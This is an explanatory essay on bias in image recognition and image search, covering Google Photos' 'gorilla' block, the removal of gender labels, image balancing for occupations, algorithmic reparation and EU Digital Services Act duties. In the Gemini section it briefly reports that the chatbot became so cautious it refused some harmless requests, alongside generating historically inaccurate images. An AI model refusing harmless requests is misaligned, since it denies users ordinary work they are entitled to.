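After Google Photos labeled two Black people "gorillas" in 2015, Google stopped the app from using the word. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (WIRED, 2018) describes a test on 40,000 pictures in which searches for "gorilla," "chimp," "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results, though the app could still find baboons and orangutans. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that searches for baboons and orangutans failed too, so Google seems to have widened the block.

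The block reliably prevents one grave insult, and few people need to search their own photographs for apes. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the block for these reasons, "at least for a while."

Two former employees told The New York Times that the error arose because Google trained the system on too few pictures of Black people, and that Google missed it because too few employees tested the app. Google says it has since diversified its image collections. But another former employee said that a Google home-security camera later mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that the company had to fix it before release.

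A block on one word can also miss related words. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes two versions of a cartoon. Apple's software labeled only the darker-skinned characters "Animals," and Google's Vision service labeled only that version "Mammals." One pair of drawings can't show how common the problem is, and a white colleague's children had also been labeled "Animal." But the example does show why a test of a block should include related words. Google reports that it has since brought its Gemini models into Photos search, so the tests from 2018 and 2023 may not describe the app today.

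### Removing "man" and "woman"

In February 2020 Google emailed developers that Cloud Vision, which labels pictures for other companies' software, would return "person" instead of "man" or "woman" (The Next Web, *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias*, 2020). VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Google's explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance." It also cites a University of Colorado study of similar services from other companies. These services were over 95 percent accurate for women and men who were not transgender, but they misidentified trans men as women 38 percent of the time and were wrong about every person with no gender identity. More training data could reduce the errors for trans men, but the services would still misclassify people with no gender identity because they offered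 only two answers.

This is the clearest case of a company asking whether a label should exist. But the change covered only a service for developers, so it gave no reason to expect that Search by Image would stop calling women "girl." The replacement label also helps only if the system applies it. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues gave six labeling services 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. Google's service applied neither "person" nor "human" to 492 of them, including 94 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men, although it labeled nearly all of these pictures "face." The paper does not date the test, which may have come before or after the change. Google Cloud introduced a new labeling model in August 2024.

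Removing labels also disadvantages people who rely on them. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) examined the descriptions that Facebook generates for blind users. Facebook's staff began with labels for the 200 things that appeared most often in a sample of photographs and removed 103, including all words for gender. They kept "beard" and "jewelry," from which a listener may guess gender anyway. In earlier research, blind users had said they wanted to know the gender, race and appearance of people in pictures on social networks. When an artist ran famous photographs through the tool, it described President Kennedy's motorcade, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car."

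Museums have found a compromise. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York tells its writers to describe whatever a sighted visitor can see, to describe skin tone without guessing ethnicity, and to mention gender only if the person clearly performs it or it can be verified. But these writers can take their time because they have far fewer images to describe. Hanley and colleagues compare one museum's 2,500 works with the 350 million pictures that people upload to Facebook each day.

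The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock would let the people in the pictures decide, arguing in the Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020) that every label on a human being should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable." A social network could ask its users, but a search engine that indexes pictures of strangers would have no practical way to ask most of them, so in effect the rule would mean no labels.

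### Balancing the pictures

Search companies have also changed which people appear in results. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah tested image search results for occupations. Google's pictures for "CEO" now matched women's share of the job, but "CEO United States" returned fewer women. They took this as a sign that Google had not corrected the bias thoroughly. Another possibility is that the longer query brings up the heads of the largest American companies, fewer than a tenth of whom were women at the time.

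Before that, Metaxa and colleagues had found almost no improvement on the 2013 figures, so there was little sign of a general correction. A balanced results page can still show women as younger than men, or every professional in a suit.

In February 2024 Google overcorrected. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for a German soldier in 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniforms resembling those of the Nazi era. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and began restoring it for some paying users that August.

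The tuning addressed a real problem, since a generator that draws every doctor as a white man is stereotyping. But Google had applied one benchmark to every request, and the images of German soldiers might have scored well in an audit of average diversity. Critics of inequality have as much reason as anyone else to object to these images, because showing the German army as multiracial hides the racism of the regime it served.

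### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Reparation* that balancing does too little. They say that researchers who try to make algorithms fair assume that society is basically meritocratic and that the task is to remove errors from it. They call this "algorithmic idealism." If past exclusion has shaped the data, a system that treats everyone alike will pass it on. They therefore want engineers to deliberately favor disadvantaged groups, taking account of how race, gender, class and disability combine.

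The main example in *Algorithmic Reparation* is the hiring program that Amazon abandoned. Amazon had left gender out of the data, but the program learned from ten years of mostly male employment records and marked down applicants from women's colleges. Engineers tried to correct this, but the program found other clues to gender. The paper proposes recording gender openly and raising the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and argues that a company that can't accept this should not use machine learning to hire.

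The proposal resembles Bourdieu's argument that equal treatment of unequally prepared pupils preserves their inequality. It departs from him because he explained how institutions hide privilege but left no formula for compensating people who lack it. To decide whom to favor and by how much, Davis and colleagues suggest involving archivists, who are experienced in choosing what to collect, and the communities a system affects. They expect public opposition and legal obstacles, since some laws restrict the use of race or gender in decisions about jobs, loans and school places. Those laws would probably matter less for the order of pictures on a results page.

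Davis and colleagues take their examples from hiring and criminal sentencing, so applying the idea to search takes some guesswork. A reparative image search might show more women engineers than the workforce contains, and a reparative web search might rank pages higher when their authors lack prestigious connections. Deciding who owes reparation is harder. Legal reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim, but Davis and colleagues drop this condition because the harm is spread across many institutions. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, supports a reparative approach but points out that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*. The 2021 article proposes redesigns but includes no trials showing that they reduce inequality.

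### Accuracy against correction

The obvious objection is that a search engine should describe the world as it is. Someone who wants to know how male a parliament is needs pictures that reflect its actual membership, and campaigners for more women in politics rely on the same facts. Another objection, in Bourdieu's own terms, is that a company exercises symbolic power on a scale no school could match when it decides what society ought to look like and shows the result to billions of people as an ordinary results page. Voters did not choose the company's values, and users might not notice them.

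Defenders of correction can reply that nobody who searches for "engineer" is asking for a statistic, and that no set of twenty pictures is the true one. Google selects the pictures by popularity, wording and other signals, so leaving the results unchanged preserves earlier choices, including those of photographers who seldom pictured women at work. A girl who sees a page full of men may also conclude that she would not belong in engineering, and she is the one harmed if the results change only when the workforce does.

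Suppose women make up 27 percent of the people in a job and a search engine raises their share of its pictures of that job to 60 percent. In experiments on familiar jobs, Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates moved by 0.07 points for each point of change in the pictures. At that rate, someone who knew the true figure would now guess about 29 percent. At the rate of 0.28 that Rohrbach and colleagues found for parliaments, the guess would be about 36 percent. If the lower rate is right, the correction misleads people very little, but it probably also does them little good by changing their estimates. It might still affect whether they feel they would belong in the job.

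Much of the dispute disappears when the parties look at particular queries. For a named parliament or a historical event, accuracy should take priority, as the Gemini pictures showed. Both sides should want to correct results that exaggerate a gap or invent one, such as the difference in age between women and men at work. They still disagree about generic queries where the pictures already match the workforce. The case for going further rests on a hoped-for benefit that nobody has measured, so a company that does so should publish its rule and let users switch it off. Google offered a similar choice in 2022 by letting people filter some beauty searches by skin tone.

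Neither policy changes who gets hired. Since results often mirror society, the larger remedies lie with employers, parties and schools.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to address some of these questions. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing under this rule in April 2023. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including harm to human dignity and to the right not to suffer discrimination. It must examine how its algorithms and use of data contribute to these risks, take reasonable and effective measures to reduce them, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 6 percent of its worldwide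 annual turnover.

Stereotyping isn't on the Act's list of risks, so a company can discuss discrimination at length without testing any image results. The first assessments appeared in November 2024. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group complained that the reports as a whole concentrated on what users post and covered too little of the risk from the companies' own designs. That makes it doubtful that the first round measured stereotyping in a way outsiders could check. A company that had done so could list the queries, groups and benchmark it used, and give the results before and after any change.

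Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for a company's internal data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They must meet conditions on independence, security and openness about funding. The Irish regulator handles applications for data from Google and Microsoft. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the company can ask for changes to it. A separate rule lets researchers access public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

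Internal data could help most in finding where a bias originated, since it could include search logs and test results that outsiders lack. To request it, researchers would have to present their project as a study of discrimination in the EU, and the records may no longer exist.

### A model finding

A report should give each of the four claims its own verdict, so that readers who reject one can still use the others. A finding on Google's pictures of occupations might read:

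In August 2020, women's average share across 685 occupations was 46 percent in US labor statistics and 42.5 percent in Google's image results. This supports the claim that search results carry gender bias, although the difference is modest and the study did not examine class. The source of the difference is unknown because the study did not separate the pictures available on the web from Google's ranking of them. Experiments show that such pictures can change people's beliefs, but not that people regard the selection as neutral. Whether the results help reproduce inequality is untested, since nobody has followed users into the labor market. The evidence therefore justifies correcting results that exaggerate the gender gap in occupations, but not promising that more women would be hired as a result.

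Common errors in such reports include:

- Calling a result "biased" without naming the harm. Katzman and colleagues show that researchers can use the same method to measure any of their four harms, so readers cannot work out from the method which one a study is about.
- Confusing numbers with rates. Barlas and colleagues state that Black women's portraits had the highest error rates. For Google, Black women had the most portraits with no label for a human being (91), but they also had the most portraits (104). Their rate of 88 percent was the lowest of any group of women.
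- Treating one company's products as a single system. While Google Photos blocked "gorilla," WIRED found that Google allowed some of its other systems to detect the animal.
- Reporting that a problem is fixed because the original query now works. Feng and Shah needed only to add the name of a country.
- Naming the people responsible because the theory says that makers pass on their values, without evidence of what they decided.
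- Recommending a remedy for a claim that nobody tested, such as balanced pictures as a cure for unequal pay.
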